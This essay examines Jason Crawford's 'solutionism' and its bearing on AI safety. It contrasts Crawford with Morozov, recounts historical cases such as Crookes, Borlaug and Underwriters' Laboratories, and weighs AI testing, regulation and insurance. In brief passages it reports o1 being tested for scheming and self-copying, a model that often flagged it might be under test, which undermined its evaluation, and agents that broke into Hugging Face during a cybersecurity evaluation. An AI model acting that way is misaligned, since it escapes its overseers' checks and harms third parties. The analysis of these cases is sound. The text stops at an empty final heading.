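# Jason Crawford's solutionism and what it says about AI risk

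## What Crawford means by solutionism

The writer Jason Crawford uses "solutionism" to mean the view that people should fully acknowledge the problems technology brings and then work hard to solve them. The solutions may be technical, legal or cultural. The critic Evgeny Morozov had already used the word to criticize the habit of treating complex social situations as neat problems with computable answers. Since 2023 Crawford has applied his version of solutionism to artificial intelligence.

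Crawford spent 18 years as a software engineer, engineering manager and startup founder, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Jason Crawford*. He then turned to the history of technology and founded a nonprofit, now called the Roots of Progress Institute. Sean Speer, who interviewed him for the Canadian outlet The Hub, dates its launch to August 2021. The institute is part of the progress movement, a loose community of writers, technologists and policy people who believe that science, technology and growth are good and that society should advance them. In Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, the editor Clara Collier traces the movement's milieu to "California techies crossed with wonky economists".

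Crawford set out the idea in July 2021 in an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review, *Why I'm a proud solutionist*. In June 2023, once AI had become a mainstream worry, he published *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, addressed to readers who favour technology and were tempted to dismiss the worry. His fullest statement of the idea is chapter 5 of *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he serialised online in 2024 and 2025. Roots of Progress' page for the book defines techno-humanism as the view that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being. In *Announcing The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, Crawford wrote that the movement needed a doctrine and that he had long intended to offer one. According to his *wrapup and publishing announcement*, MIT Press will publish a revised version, which he expects in early 2027.

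"AI risk" in these texts covers accidents, misuse and misalignment. Accidents can happen without malice or very capable AI. Writing for The Roots of Progress, Crawford asks readers to imagine AI in control of cars, cargo ships, power plants and financial markets, where a simple software bug could cause a disaster. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, such as by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The second half of the chapter, *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, lists "rogue AI" among the harms of progress, next to pollution and carcinogens. It also describes how testers examined OpenAI's o1 model for both misuse and misalignment, checking whether it would help someone build a weapon and whether it would scheme against its user or copy itself to another computer.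 The distinctions matter because a remedy for one harm may do nothing for another; for example, a model that refuses every request for a weapon recipe can still crash a power grid because of a bug.

### Complacency and defeatism

Crawford defines solutionism largely by what it rejects. In the first half of the chapter, *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism*, he describes two kinds of blindness. Complacent optimists deny or play down problems, while defeatist pessimists deny that solutions are possible. He thinks both attitudes encourage passivity, because people have no reason to act if they see no problem or no way to solve it.

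In his 2021 article, Crawford objects to people adopting optimism or pessimism as an identity, though not to optimism or pessimism about a particular question. Writers such as Steven Pinker and Hans Rosling became "New Optimists", their opponents accused them of blindness to poverty and nuclear war, and the economist Robert Gordon called himself the "prophet of pessimism". The labels combine two estimates, how bad a problem is and how likely people are to solve it, and a person can be pessimistic about the first and optimistic about the second. Crawford therefore uses the phrase "neither optimists nor pessimists, but solutionists", which he repeats in his newsletter note on the article, *Why I'm a proud solutionist (in MIT Tech Review)*. He also says that techno-solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technological solution, is wrong.

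### Crookes and the wheat problem

Crawford's main example is a speech by Sir William Crookes, the chemist who discovered thallium. On 7 September 1898, Crookes addressed the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Bristol as its president. The audience expected a review of the year's science, but he told them that England and other nations were in "deadly peril" of running out of food.

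Crookes made his case mostly with arithmetic in his *Address of the President before the British Association*. He estimated that the world had 516.5 million "bread-eaters", by which he meant chiefly people of European descent, and their number was growing by more than six million a year. He reviewed the wheat lands country by country and concluded that farmers could add about 100 million acres at most. At the world's average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, that land would produce 1,270 million bushels, just enough to cover the growth in demand until 1931, after which demand would exceed supply.

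If farmers could not plant more land, they had to grow more wheat on each acre. The 163 million acres then under wheat gave about 2,070 million bushels. Crookes expected the world to need 3,260 million thirty years later, which the same acres could supply at 20 bushels each. He estimated the fertiliser required from a trial field at Rothamsted, an English agricultural station. The field had yielded 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure, and 36.4 over the next thirteen with a heavy dressing of sodium nitrate and other minerals. Each extra bushel had taken almost 23 pounds of nitrate. Reaching 20 bushels meant adding 7.3 on every acre, which would take 12 million tons of nitrate a year on top of the 1.25 million the world already used. Chile, the only large source, exported about 1.2 million tons, and Crookes reckoned that its deposits would last no more than four years at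 the higher rate.

The air held plenty of nitrogen, but wheat cannot use it as a gas. The nitrogen must first be "fixed", or combined into a compound such as ammonia or nitrate, which happens slowly in nature. Crookes called on chemists to fix it artificially, and suggested a method based on his 1892 demonstration that a strong electric current makes air burn and produces nitric acid. Working from a laboratory result of Lord Rayleigh's, he estimated that cheap hydroelectric power from Niagara could make nitrate at £5 a ton, compared with £7 10s. for Chilean nitrate.

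Crawford writes that by 1913 the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had an industrial process for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. By 1925 it supplied 36% of the world's nitrogen fertiliser, and today it supplies over 99%. A reviewer of Vaclav Smil's history of the process wrote in American Scientist that at least two-fifths of humanity owes its dietary nitrogen to synthetic ammonia.

The forecast itself did much worse. In 1931 the world harvested a record wheat crop. Crawford acknowledges that yields had risen somewhat but acreage had risen more, which Crookes had thought hardly possible. Plant breeders had produced wheat that could stand drought, and tractors had made fields so much cheaper to work that poor land was worth sowing. Crookes had surveyed the land that was profitable to farm with the methods of 1898 and treated it as nearly all the land there was. His own remedy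 had also been slow to raise yields. In the 1917 edition of *The Wheat Problem*, the book he made from the speech, he complained of a "very poor increase of yield" over twenty years. His electrical process did go into commercial use in Norway, but it lost out to the synthesis of ammonia, which needed no cheap electricity.

Crawford judges that Crookes was "essentially correct" about both the problem and the solution. That is generous, because the world got past 1931 thanks more to tractors and plant breeders than to chemists, and synthetic ammonia became indispensable only as the population kept growing. Crookes did allow for error, describing the speech as a warning rather than a prophecy and inviting friends and critics to stone him as a false prophet if the unforeseen proved him wrong.

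Giffen, the complacent optimist of the story, was also only partly right. Reviewing *The Wheat Problem* for the journal Nature, he held that nobody should attempt precise forecasts of this kind, and events bore him out. But he also thought it unfortunate that Crookes had attached the idea of fixing nitrogen, which Giffen considered of purely scientific interest, to an alarmist paper about statistics. Billions of people would come to depend on that idea. For Crawford's purpose, Giffen's mistake about nitrogen matters more than his being right about forecasts, since the point of a warning is to get useful work started.

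Crawford describes Crookes's attitude as "pessimism of the intellect" with "optimism of the will", a phrase that the French writer Romain Rolland originated and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci made famous. It means estimating the danger from the facts, without letting hope affect the estimate, and then acting on the assumption that effort can change the result. Because Crookes's alarm was based on facts, it could also end when the facts changed, and Crawford considers this a mark of the solutionist.

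### Borlaug and the Ehrlichs

The food problem came back in the 1960s, when world population growth peaked. Paul and Anne Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by claiming that the battle to feed humanity was already over, and that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s despite any crash programmes. They wanted population control, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

Norman Borlaug had meanwhile been breeding wheat in Mexico with Rockefeller Foundation money. His first problem was stem rust, an incurable fungus that could destroy a whole harvest. A few plants came through outbreaks unaffected, so he and his assistants searched for such plants among tens of thousands of varieties and crossed the promising ones by hand. The new wheat resisted rust, but it responded so well to fertiliser that it grew top-heavy and fell over, so they crossed it with short-stalked varieties.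 Each kilogram of nitrogen added 20 to 25 kilograms of grain with the resulting wheat, compared with about 10 with the old tall wheat. By 1968 Mexican yields had risen from 760 pounds an acre to almost 2,500, and the seed was succeeding in India and Pakistan. Since then, by Crawford's figures, the daily calorie supply per person has risen 28% in India and 20% in Pakistan, while their combined population has almost tripled.

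Crawford calculates that if India's birth rate had stayed at its 1960 level, the country would have had only about 10% more people in 1990. So the extra food mattered much more than falling birth rates, at least over those decades. It did not end hunger. The New Atlantis' *Breakfast for Eight Billion* estimates that almost one in ten people still lack enough to eat, and blames low incomes and poor distribution, since farmers now grow enough for everyone. Plant breeding cannot fix those problems. Borlaug shared some of the Ehrlichs' worry about population growth, and warned of the "Population Monster" in his 1970 Nobel speech.

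Crawford's contrast with the Ehrlichs is effective, but it fits his own definition badly. He says that defeatism encourages passivity, while his evidence about the Ehrlichs better supports a charge of misdirected action. They proposed a federal department with sweeping powers over population and urged Washington to press India towards compulsory sterilisation. They had given up on one kind of solution, growing more food, and that despair made coercion look reasonable to them. Crawford describes the results at length, including more than eight million sterilisations in India in 1975 alone.

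These stories show that a person can warn of danger without opposing progress, and that a forecast of disaster under present methods can fail because someone changes the methods. They don't show how often that happens, because Crawford picked these cases knowing how they ended. The other examples he works through in the chapter (electrical fires, toxic drugs, smog) are successes too. If nitrogen had proved harder to fix, Crookes would have had the same attitude, but the outcome would have been different. A fair count would include the dangers that people saw clearly and worked on for years but failed to overcome.

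The wheat problem also left room for mistakes. Crookes warned of a shortage thirty years ahead, a shortage would have raised prices well before it killed anyone, and a failed experiment in nitrogen fixation had minor consequences. A reader replying to *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* on the forum LessWrong contrasted such problems with ones where a single mistake could doom everyone.

### How much optimism the view needs

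*Techno-Optimism*, by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out what an optimist about technology would have to defend. Danaher treats optimism as a stance, a set of beliefs and attitudes that commits a person over time, much as a policy does. Optimists hold that the good prevails over the bad, and techno-optimists add that technology plays a key part in making it prevail. If life is bad on the whole, a slight improvement, such as one more ice cream a week for everyone, is no ground for optimism. An optimist may hold that the good prevails necessarily, probably or just possibly.

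Danaher argues that to defend any version of techno-optimism, one must establish what the facts are and which values to judge them by, then show that the good outweighs the bad by those values and that technology is a large part of the reason. Each step is open to dispute. Critics say, for example, that technology alone is insufficient, or that the gains are unsustainable. Danaher concludes that no one can robustly defend the strong forms, because that would require knowledge no one has, but that a modest form may be defensible. If a good future is possible and human action can help bring it about, people have a reason to stay optimistic, because optimism encourages the work that makes such a future likelier.

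Solutionism is close to this modest form, but in one respect it assumes less. Crookes did not need to believe that good outweighs evil in the world; he needed a real problem and a plausible way to solve it. Crawford's broader techno-humanism, however, holds that material progress leads to human progress, so it takes on most of the burden that Danaher describes. The two writers agree most closely about agency. Danaher points out that an optimist can also be a fatalist who expects technology to rescue humanity whatever anyone does, an attitude Crawford would call complacency.

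The mere possibility of a solution is weak support for optimism, though, and Danaher grants that one might doubt whether it can sustain any. It gives people a reason to look for a solution, but how much they should rely on finding one in time depends on how hard the problem is and how much harm a mistake would do.

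## How it differs from the solutionism Morozov attacks

Someone has to define a problem before anyone can estimate how hard it is. Evgeny Morozov, a Belarus-born writer on technology and politics, thinks people in Silicon Valley define problems far too quickly. Crawford calls himself a proud solutionist, while Morozov introduces himself on Bluesky as a "hater of solutionism". They mostly mean different things by the word, but part of Morozov's criticism also applies to Crawford.

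### Morozov's case

Morozov made "solutionism" a familiar insult with *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He took the word from architecture and urban planning, where critics used it for an unhealthy taste for grand, narrow-minded answers to complicated and disputed problems. He calls the term "unabashedly pejorative". World Wide Words, a site about the English language, dates the related word "solutionist" to 1885 and notes that it came to mean a solver of crossword puzzles.

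Morozov applies the term "solutionism" to the ideology that justifies treating social life as a set of computable problems, or as processes that the right algorithm can optimise. He objects more to how solutionists define problems than to the fixes they propose. He agrees with the design theorist Michael Dobbins that solutionists presume their problems instead of investigating them.

Morozov argues that an investigation would sometimes show there was no problem at all, because inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity can be virtues in politics and everyday life, even when someone invents an easy way to eliminate them. A New Scientist article quoted by World Wide Words gives the example of the computer engineer Gordon Bell, who wanted to catalogue everything and so treated imperfect human memory as a fault to repair, though people may be glad to forget some things, such as an old quarrel.

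Morozov's longest example in the excerpt is online education. Start-ups were then offering courses to hundreds of thousands of students, who graded each other's work and never met an instructor. Such courses may work well for teaching facts, but Morozov thinks universities exist to teach critical thinking. He cites Pamela Hieronymi, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who described education as training in the use of information, which people need more as information becomes easier to get. He also cites Adam Falk, the president of Williams College, who reported that face-to-face contact with professors predicted students' intellectual success there better than their subject or grades did. The start-up Coursera, by contrast, averaged the letter grades given by five random classmates. Morozov fears that cost-conscious administrators will choose whatever produces the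 most graduates per dollar, and that support for more demanding reforms will then fade.

Falk's finding comes from one small college and doesn't show what an online course is worth to someone who could not attend any college. But it supports Morozov's narrower point that a company can solve "education" by changing what the word means.

Morozov accepts that climate change, obesity and declining trust in politics are important and need immediate action, but he denies that their urgency justifies every clean new technological remedy. He also knows that he can sound conservative. He admits to using all three stock arguments against reform that the social theorist Albert Hirschman identified: that it will make matters worse, that it will achieve nothing, and that it will endanger earlier gains.

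### What Crawford's disclaimer answers

Crawford rejects techno-solutionism in a short passage of the *Manifesto* because some solutions come from law, education or culture, and often from a combination. His example is road safety. Engineers contributed seat belts, air bags and anti-lock brakes, and road systems improved with traffic lights and divided highways. Driver's education, licensing and moral campaigns against drunk driving also made the roads safer.

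This separates him from an older idea, the technological fix. In *Le solutionnisme technologique*, a 2025 study for the French think tank Ifri, Benjamin Pajot traces techno-solutionism partly to Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Weinberg wanted technology to solve social problems while changing people's habits and norms as little as possible. A campaign against drunk driving works by changing habits and norms, so Crawford has a good answer to the charge of relying on technology alone. He then writes mainly about technical work, but he explains that he is correcting a history that gives activists and lawmakers most of the credit.

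This answer doesn't address Morozov's deeper objection, because a law or a campaign can rest on a badly defined problem just as a gadget can. Every measure on Crawford's list makes driving safer without reducing how much people need to drive. In *The AI We Deserve*, a Boston Review essay excerpted on the blog jmason.ie (2024), Morozov writes that he could use AI services to build himself a language-learning app, and that it might be highly effective. But he doubts whether society wants such a thing, and wonders if it is like driving a car where a train would do. A planner who thought about roads this way might count a new railway line as a safety measure.

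Crawford could reply that he does ask people to investigate, starting at the first hint of a problem, and then to measure and diagnose it. When electricity led to unexplained fires, for example, some people suspected arson until investigators found faulty wiring. But those investigators were looking for a cause, and everyone already agreed that fires were bad. Crawford's remarks on medicine come closer to Morozov's concern. He argues that the speed at which new drugs reach the market is not progress in itself, because the purpose of drugs is healthy lives. Morozov objects to counting graduates per dollar for much the same reason.

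Crawford also accepts that new technology creates new problems, and he asks each time whether the new problem is better to have than the old one. Pajot sees this process more darkly, as a race to deploy ever more technology, even to repair the damage technology has done. Crawford's test is a reasonable way to tell progress from such a race, but it requires a value judgement, and he does not say who should make it. A driver and someone who lives beside the motorway may rank the same two problems differently. Even the assessment of Borlaug's success depends on whether the problem is defined as a shortage of grain or as hunger itself.

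A partial solution can still be well worth having. *Three Cheers for Solutionism?* (2020) makes this case with the Covid-19 vaccines, which changed the conditions of the problem without undoing America's political and institutional failures in the pandemic. Morozov could agree about vaccines, since he never claimed that every problem is a virtue in disguise. Some critics would concede less. In *On the Grounds of Solutionism*, Cunningham, Benabdallah and colleagues (2023) raise the possibility that designers help to perpetuate racial injustice by treating it as a problem paired with a solution. If they are right, Crawford cannot meet the objection by investigating more carefully, because he would still be looking for a solution.

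### Morozov on safe AI

In June 2023, the same month as Crawford's plea on AI safety, the New York Times ran Morozov's essay *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*. The essay discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman had described as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Morozov uses "A.G.I.-ism" for the belief that such systems are inevitable and that safe ones would benefit everyone. He considers it a revival of what he had called solutionism ten years earlier. By then he put more weight on money, and wrote that "digital neoliberalism" would be just as good a name.

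Morozov thinks the real risks of AGI are political, so making it safe would not remove them. He expects companies to offer subsidised services until public bodies depend on them, and then to raise prices when investors want their money back. Some towns had already used Uber in place of public transport and then faced higher prices. He also fears that AI will help people put up with bad conditions that governments should change. His example is a 2017 venture that rewarded Chicago commuters for avoiding a subway line at peak times, although the line needed more public funding.

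Morozov objects to a proposed "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety" because he thinks it assumes there is no alternative to AGI, and he would prefer a project of that size for culture and education. This is his weakest argument, because a government can pay for research into a danger without endorsing whatever causes it. If companies are building AGI anyway, spending on culture and education instead will not prevent an accident. His point about dependence is much stronger. An AI system could do exactly what its makers and users intended and still leave a city relying on a supplier it cannot afford. A safety programme limited to accidents, misuse and misalignment would miss that harm.

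Crawford's plea also largely skips the question of whether AI should be developed. Writing for The Roots of Progress, he asks how to develop safe AI and how to develop AI safely, and he wants a solution that allows development to continue. He doesn't think AI is inevitable, since he worries that regulators could stall it for decades, as he believes they did with nuclear power. But he assumes it is worth having, and he had little reason to argue the point to readers who already favoured technology. He does urge them to set the political quarrel aside, think the matter through and help identify the risks, which invites them to investigate at least half of the question.

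### Who judges when AI is ready

In *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* (2025), Yulu Pi of the University of Warwick extends the criticism to the whole field of AI safety. Pi uses "techno-solutionism" more broadly than Crawford does, to include failing to question how a problem is framed.

Pi first objects that the field treats AGI as inevitable and works only on managing its risks, which leaves out whether the public wants AGI and, if not, whether it could stop it. Pi points out that societies have limited research on nuclear weapons and human embryos. Embryo research is the better precedent, because the main nuclear treaties came after several countries had the bomb. Pi also cites experts' wide disagreement about when or whether AGI will arrive, but they mostly disagree about how hard AGI is to build, and a society might be unable to stop even a technology that is hard to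 build. The objection is also too sweeping, because at least some of the people worried about AI thought its development could be controlled. In 2023, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others signed a letter calling for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI.

The commentary is stronger on institutional power. Companies building AGI also fund safety research and hire independent researchers, which gives them influence over the questions researchers ask. According to Pi, many of the organisations that test AI models share funders with the policy institutes that recommend testing as the main way to govern AI. Pi does not identify a test that came out wrong because of these conflicts of interest, but they still matter for Crawford, who calls outside testers "the Underwriters' Laboratories of AI", after the American body that tested electrical goods. That body was sponsored by fire insurers, who lost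 money when buildings burned down. A tester that depends on AI companies for access or income has less reason to tell them about problems.

Pi also objects to government by closed circles of experts, such as the invited participants at the UK's AI Safety Summit. The organisers of France's AI Action Summit did better by holding an open consultation, which drew more than 10,000 contributions from citizens and 200 experts, though mostly from European and American perspectives. The turnout shows that many people want a say, but not that their contributions changed any decision.

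Crawford ends his chapter by telling researchers at the frontier of technology that they see the dangers first and understand them best, and that "it is up to you to judge when it is ready". Pi would probably dislike this message. In Crawford's account, activists and governments can help to solve problems after they arise. He is at least partly right about who understands the dangers, since a public consultation is unlikely to reveal that a model will try to copy itself to another computer. But calling a technology ready also means deciding how much risk other people should bear, and for what benefit. Researchers have no special expertise in that, and many work for companies that profit from a release.

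Crawford's own historical account supports the opposite view. A 1938 US law made drug companies test their products for safety before selling them, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, a public agency, worked out how to do the tests. His message can be read as an appeal to researchers' consciences rather than a proposal to let them make the final decisions, since he calls safety part of their "sacred responsibility". But in 2023 he was wary of a new agency that would demand proof of safety before approving any AI system, and he leaves unclear who else should make the final decisions.

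More consultation would not satisfy Morozov either. In *Socialism After AI* (The Ideas Letter; published in Spanish as *El socialismo después de la IA*, 2026), he criticises Aaron Benanav's plan for democratic boards that would direct investment by several criteria, such as ecology, care and free time. He argues that people form their values partly by using a technology, so they have no fixed standard for governing it from outside. Chatbots became part of everyday life without a vote, and using them is already changing what people think about authorship, teaching and intimacy. Morozov wants many institutions to try different kinds of AI and to change or abandon them as they learn. A city might run open models in its schools and clinics under rules that residents set, while artists and archivists build other models for endangered languages.

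Morozov's position is closer to Crawford's than either man's label suggests. In a passage quoted by href.leiden.digital from the Boston Review essay, Morozov refuses to side with "the realists or the refuseniks", much as Crawford refuses to side with optimists or pessimists. Both also expect people to learn by trying things. But Crawford mainly wants to learn how to make AI safe and useful, whereas Morozov wants people to discover which uses are worth having. Morozov's approach suits schools and clinics, where a city can drop a model that makes teaching or care worse. It helps much less with a model that could show someone how to make a biological weapon, because people already know they don't want that use and may not be able to undo the first failure.

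## Safety as part of progress, and what follows for AI

When people cannot undo a failure, they have to find the danger before it hurts anyone. Crawford supports looking for dangers early and doesn't think this holds back progress. He considers safety a product of progress, like wealth, and expects AI to become safer much as electricity, cars and drugs did.

### How the argument works

Crawford, writing for The Roots of Progress, begins with the dangers people faced before modern technology. Fire, plague, famine and shipwreck killed people of all ages, often without warning. Technology has since removed much of that danger. If the point of progress is human well-being, then fewer deaths count as progress, just as higher incomes do.

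Technology also created dangers, including boiler explosions, car crashes and radiation. Early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost their hands. Crawford still considers the X-ray machine an advance, and he counts making it safe as a further advance. The problem was that safety came late, because people learned about dangers from accidents.

Crawford thinks looking for harms earlier has become rational. When cholera or a mine collapse could kill anyone on any day, people worried less about one more risk. Now that the background risk is low, they want new technology to start out as safe as the rest of their lives.

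This step needs further support, because a product that kills a thousand people does as much harm in a safe century as in a dangerous one. But the harm done by waiting does change. When infections killed people of all ages, delaying an antibiotic by a year meant many deaths, whereas delaying a better phone by a year causes none. So the case for testing first is strongest where people lose little by waiting, and a treatment for a disease that still kills many people should have a quicker path to release.

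### Speed, safety and progress

In the *Manifesto*, Crawford writes that there is "no such tradeoff" between safety and progress. A few pages later he admits that drugs would reach the market faster if nobody tested them. The two statements are consistent because he counts healthy lives, not new drugs, as progress. Testing delays new drugs, but patients may still end up healthier because it keeps poisons off the market. Speed and safety compete, and the best balance between them is the one that does the most for health.

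That makes "no tradeoff" a weaker claim than it sounds, because it doesn't show that any particular safety rule is worth having. A rule that causes more deaths than it prevents would count as a step backwards. In an essay on regulatory agencies, Crawford (2023) thinks many rules fail this test. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that the boards that review the ethics of American medical research save a handful of people a year, while the delays they cause kill between 10,000 and 100,000. The wide range shows how rough the estimate is. People who want more testing and people who want less can agree that safety is part of progress and still disagree about almost every rule.

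### Underwriters' Laboratories

Crawford's best example of safety as technical work is Underwriters' Laboratories (UL). Investigators traced the unexplained fires of the early 1890s to faulty wiring and appliances. One insurance executive then pointed out that petroleum had caused some of the worst fires of the 1850s, and that people had then learned its properties and written rules for using it safely. He saw no reason they couldn't do the same for electricity.

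The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, a testing office backed by insurers with their own capital at stake.

UL's engineers tested electrical wire by measuring the copper, rubber and cotton, bending and stretching the wire, and putting it in water to see whether current leaked. They also allowed for misuse, including by boys who might push small objects into a machine. One manufacturer planned to sell an electric toaster for ten cents. The engineers stood the toaster on a bare pine board with a square of asbestos in place of the bread, and within six minutes it was engulfed in flames. They tested building columns in a furnace with a hydraulic ram, which pressed down with the weight of many storeys while the column heated.

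A manufacturer could send in an unusually good sample, so UL also bought goods on the open market and inspected hundreds of factories. Buyers came to trust its label enough to pay more for products that carried it, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for testing. By 1923 UL had tested over 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labelling more than half a billion items a year.

In his exchange with Collier, Crawford goes too far when he says that only UL's work made the dramatic fall in fires possible. In his own chapter, he blames many of the great city fires on candles, oil lamps and stoves, most of which electricity replaced. But UL's story shows how much engineering is needed to meet an apparently simple demand such as "sell only safe wire". It also shows that a private body can do this work, provided that someone who pays for it loses money when the tests are wrong.

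### Smog and poisonous drugs

Reducing smog from cars took laws as well as an invention. In 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a catalytic converter, a small box of coated ceramic rods that turned combustible exhaust gases into carbon dioxide and water. Converters became standard on new American cars only in 1975, after California and the federal government had passed laws requiring drastic cuts in emissions. By then the car companies had also adjusted their engines, and General Motors had shown two steam cars that got less than about ten miles to the gallon. From 1981 an improved converter removed nitrogen oxides too. By the early 1980s emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were 96% below their 1960s levels, and nitrogen oxides were down 76%.

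The drug tests that the 1938 law required took similar work. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed two decades to develop them, and their 1959 guidelines called for tests on at least three species, including one non-rodent.

### From seat belts to AI

Crawford's 2023 essay for The Roots of Progress places AI in this history. He argues that inventing seat belts was part of progress in cars, and that designing good safety mechanisms will be part of progress in AI. He notes that people were already testing AI for a wide range of harms when it was still at the stage of chatbots and image generators.

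He also calls safety "the only politically viable path". He argues that technologists who dismiss the risks lose credibility with a public that is already worried. The public will adopt someone's plan, so technologists who want development to continue should offer one that allows it. He saw two possible futures for the United States. Regulators could stall AI, as he thinks they stalled nuclear power, or companies could introduce it cautiously and in small steps, as they were doing with self-driving cars.

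One reader replied that hardly anyone opposes safety itself, but objected to too much safety too soon, because engineers can't foresee what effective safeguards will look like before the systems exist. That is a fair objection to detailed rules written in advance, but a weaker one to testing, since engineers find out what safeguards they need by testing.

So far the United States has not fully taken either path. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), a law that California's governor signed in September 2025 requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and their safeguards against them. A year earlier he had vetoed a version that put more weight on liability for harm.

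### What Crawford accepts and rejects

Crawford was more specific in his 2024 exchange with Clara Collier. He wants companies to test models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards. He also favours responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. He wants society to strengthen its defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them. His examples include monitoring wastewater for viruses, developing vaccines faster, and SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA.

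Crawford opposes new agencies that would review and approve AI systems before release, especially if they saw their job as ensuring that systems were "proven safe". He also opposes licences for AI chips, computing clusters or training runs, and the worldwide tracking needed to enforce them. He accepts differential technology development, which means steering research so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. But he complains that its supporters rarely say which technologies they mean, and that without this detail the idea turns into general calls to slow down.

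In July 2023, Crawford had also discussed insurance, subsidies and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find and report flaws) for AI risk on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI* (2023). All three would encourage safer work through money rather than by requiring permission.

Hardening society has a large advantage over the other measures on the list because nobody has to predict which AI system will go wrong. Better wastewater monitoring, for example, helps against both natural and engineered viruses. The other measures mostly depend on AI companies choosing to adopt them. In his February 2026 digest in *The Roots of Progress*, Crawford (2026) quotes Chris Painter, who works on preparedness for advanced AI, on the weakness of this arrangement. A company that adopts costly safeguards alone has reason to fear that a less cautious competitor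 will overtake it.

In the digest, Crawford also takes misalignment seriously. Anthropic researchers had suggested that powerful AI might fail in a confused way, more like an industrial accident than a machine single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal. Crawford agrees that people have underrated accidents, but he doubts that the finding will hold, because AI systems are rapidly becoming more coherent. A more coherent system is also better at pursuing a wrong goal. He also mentions other Anthropic research on people who hand their judgement over to a chatbot and later regret what it led them to believe or do.

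### The trouble with approval

The smog and drug stories create a difficulty for Crawford. Car companies cut emissions because the law required it, and the 1938 act gave the FDA power to approve every new drug before sale, which is very close to what he rejects for AI.

Crawford replies that approval agencies have one-sided incentives. In his essay on agencies, he explains that officials suffer if they approve something harmful but face no consequences for people who die waiting. Rules therefore tighten after each disaster and rarely loosen. He quotes a former FDA official whose team was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The official's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

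Crawford's main warning is nuclear power. In the 1960s it was on course to supply roughly as much electricity as the whole world uses today, but it levelled off at about 10%. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires companies to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Crawford argues that, in practice, the regulator considers a precaution reasonable as long as nuclear power still costs about the same as its rivals. Any saving then lets the regulator demand more safety, so nuclear power can never become cheap.

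He grants that the cause of the rising costs is controversial, and that some other countries apply the same principle more sensibly. These concessions weaken his case against approval in general, because they suggest that much depends on how an agency is run. His account of the 1938 act also suggests this. The FDA had 60 days to respond to an application, and if it missed the deadline, the company could sell the drug. Over the next fifteen years or so, American mortality fell faster than at any other time in the century, so Crawford thinks the agency can't have overreached too badly.

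An AI regulator with a similar deadline would avoid much of what Crawford fears. But a dangerous system could go on sale because the reviewers ran out of time, which is a serious flaw if the system's first failure could be a catastrophe. Collier cites aviation as proof that a competent regulator can be good for an industry, and Crawford himself says that building codes and restaurant inspections seem to have made people safer without destroying those industries.

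Another option would be to copy the emission laws, which set a result and let companies decide how to achieve it. But nobody can measure the risk of an AI model the way an engineer can measure what comes out of an exhaust pipe.

### Private testers and insurers

Crawford would rather rely on private testers such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but a case he reports in his own digest suggests that such testing can be inconclusive. Another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, examined Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought it had learned little from the result and declined to give a formal assessment. UL never had this problem, because products such as toasters don't behave differently when they are being tested.

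Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weil attributes the breach to weakened safeguards and failed containment. A rule that applied only at a model's release would have come too late to prevent it, whether a public agency or a private tester enforced the rule.

Weil's main concern is who pays the testers. Manufacturers now pay UL, and he thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want honest tests. With AI, much of the risk falls on strangers. A company whose systems are hacked by someone else's AI model was never the developer's customer and had no chance to choose a safer product.

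Several recent proposals would nevertheless let developers choose and pay their own examiners. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors who report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. Weil compares these arrangements to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies had a reason to be lenient because the firms they rated could take their business elsewhere.

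Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would have to pay claims if it underestimated the risk, and would lose the client if it overestimated it. It could hire the same experts an auditor would, keep monitoring the developer, and make coverage depend on fixing problems. The plan suits Crawford's preferences well. He attributes an eventual fall of around 90% in injury rates to a change in liability law that made it easier for injured factory workers to win compensation. The plan would still need a law, and a developer that couldn't afford the premium might have to slow down, which Weil regards as the system working as intended.

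Insurance is much less useful for the largest disasters. Weil cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any private insurer could pay. An insurer that would go bankrupt in such a disaster has little reason to charge for the risk, so Weil wants public oversight of such risks. Even for smaller harms, the market may develop slowly. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers never built the means to check their clients' security, which would have let them reduce the risk as well as price it.

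### Waymo's record

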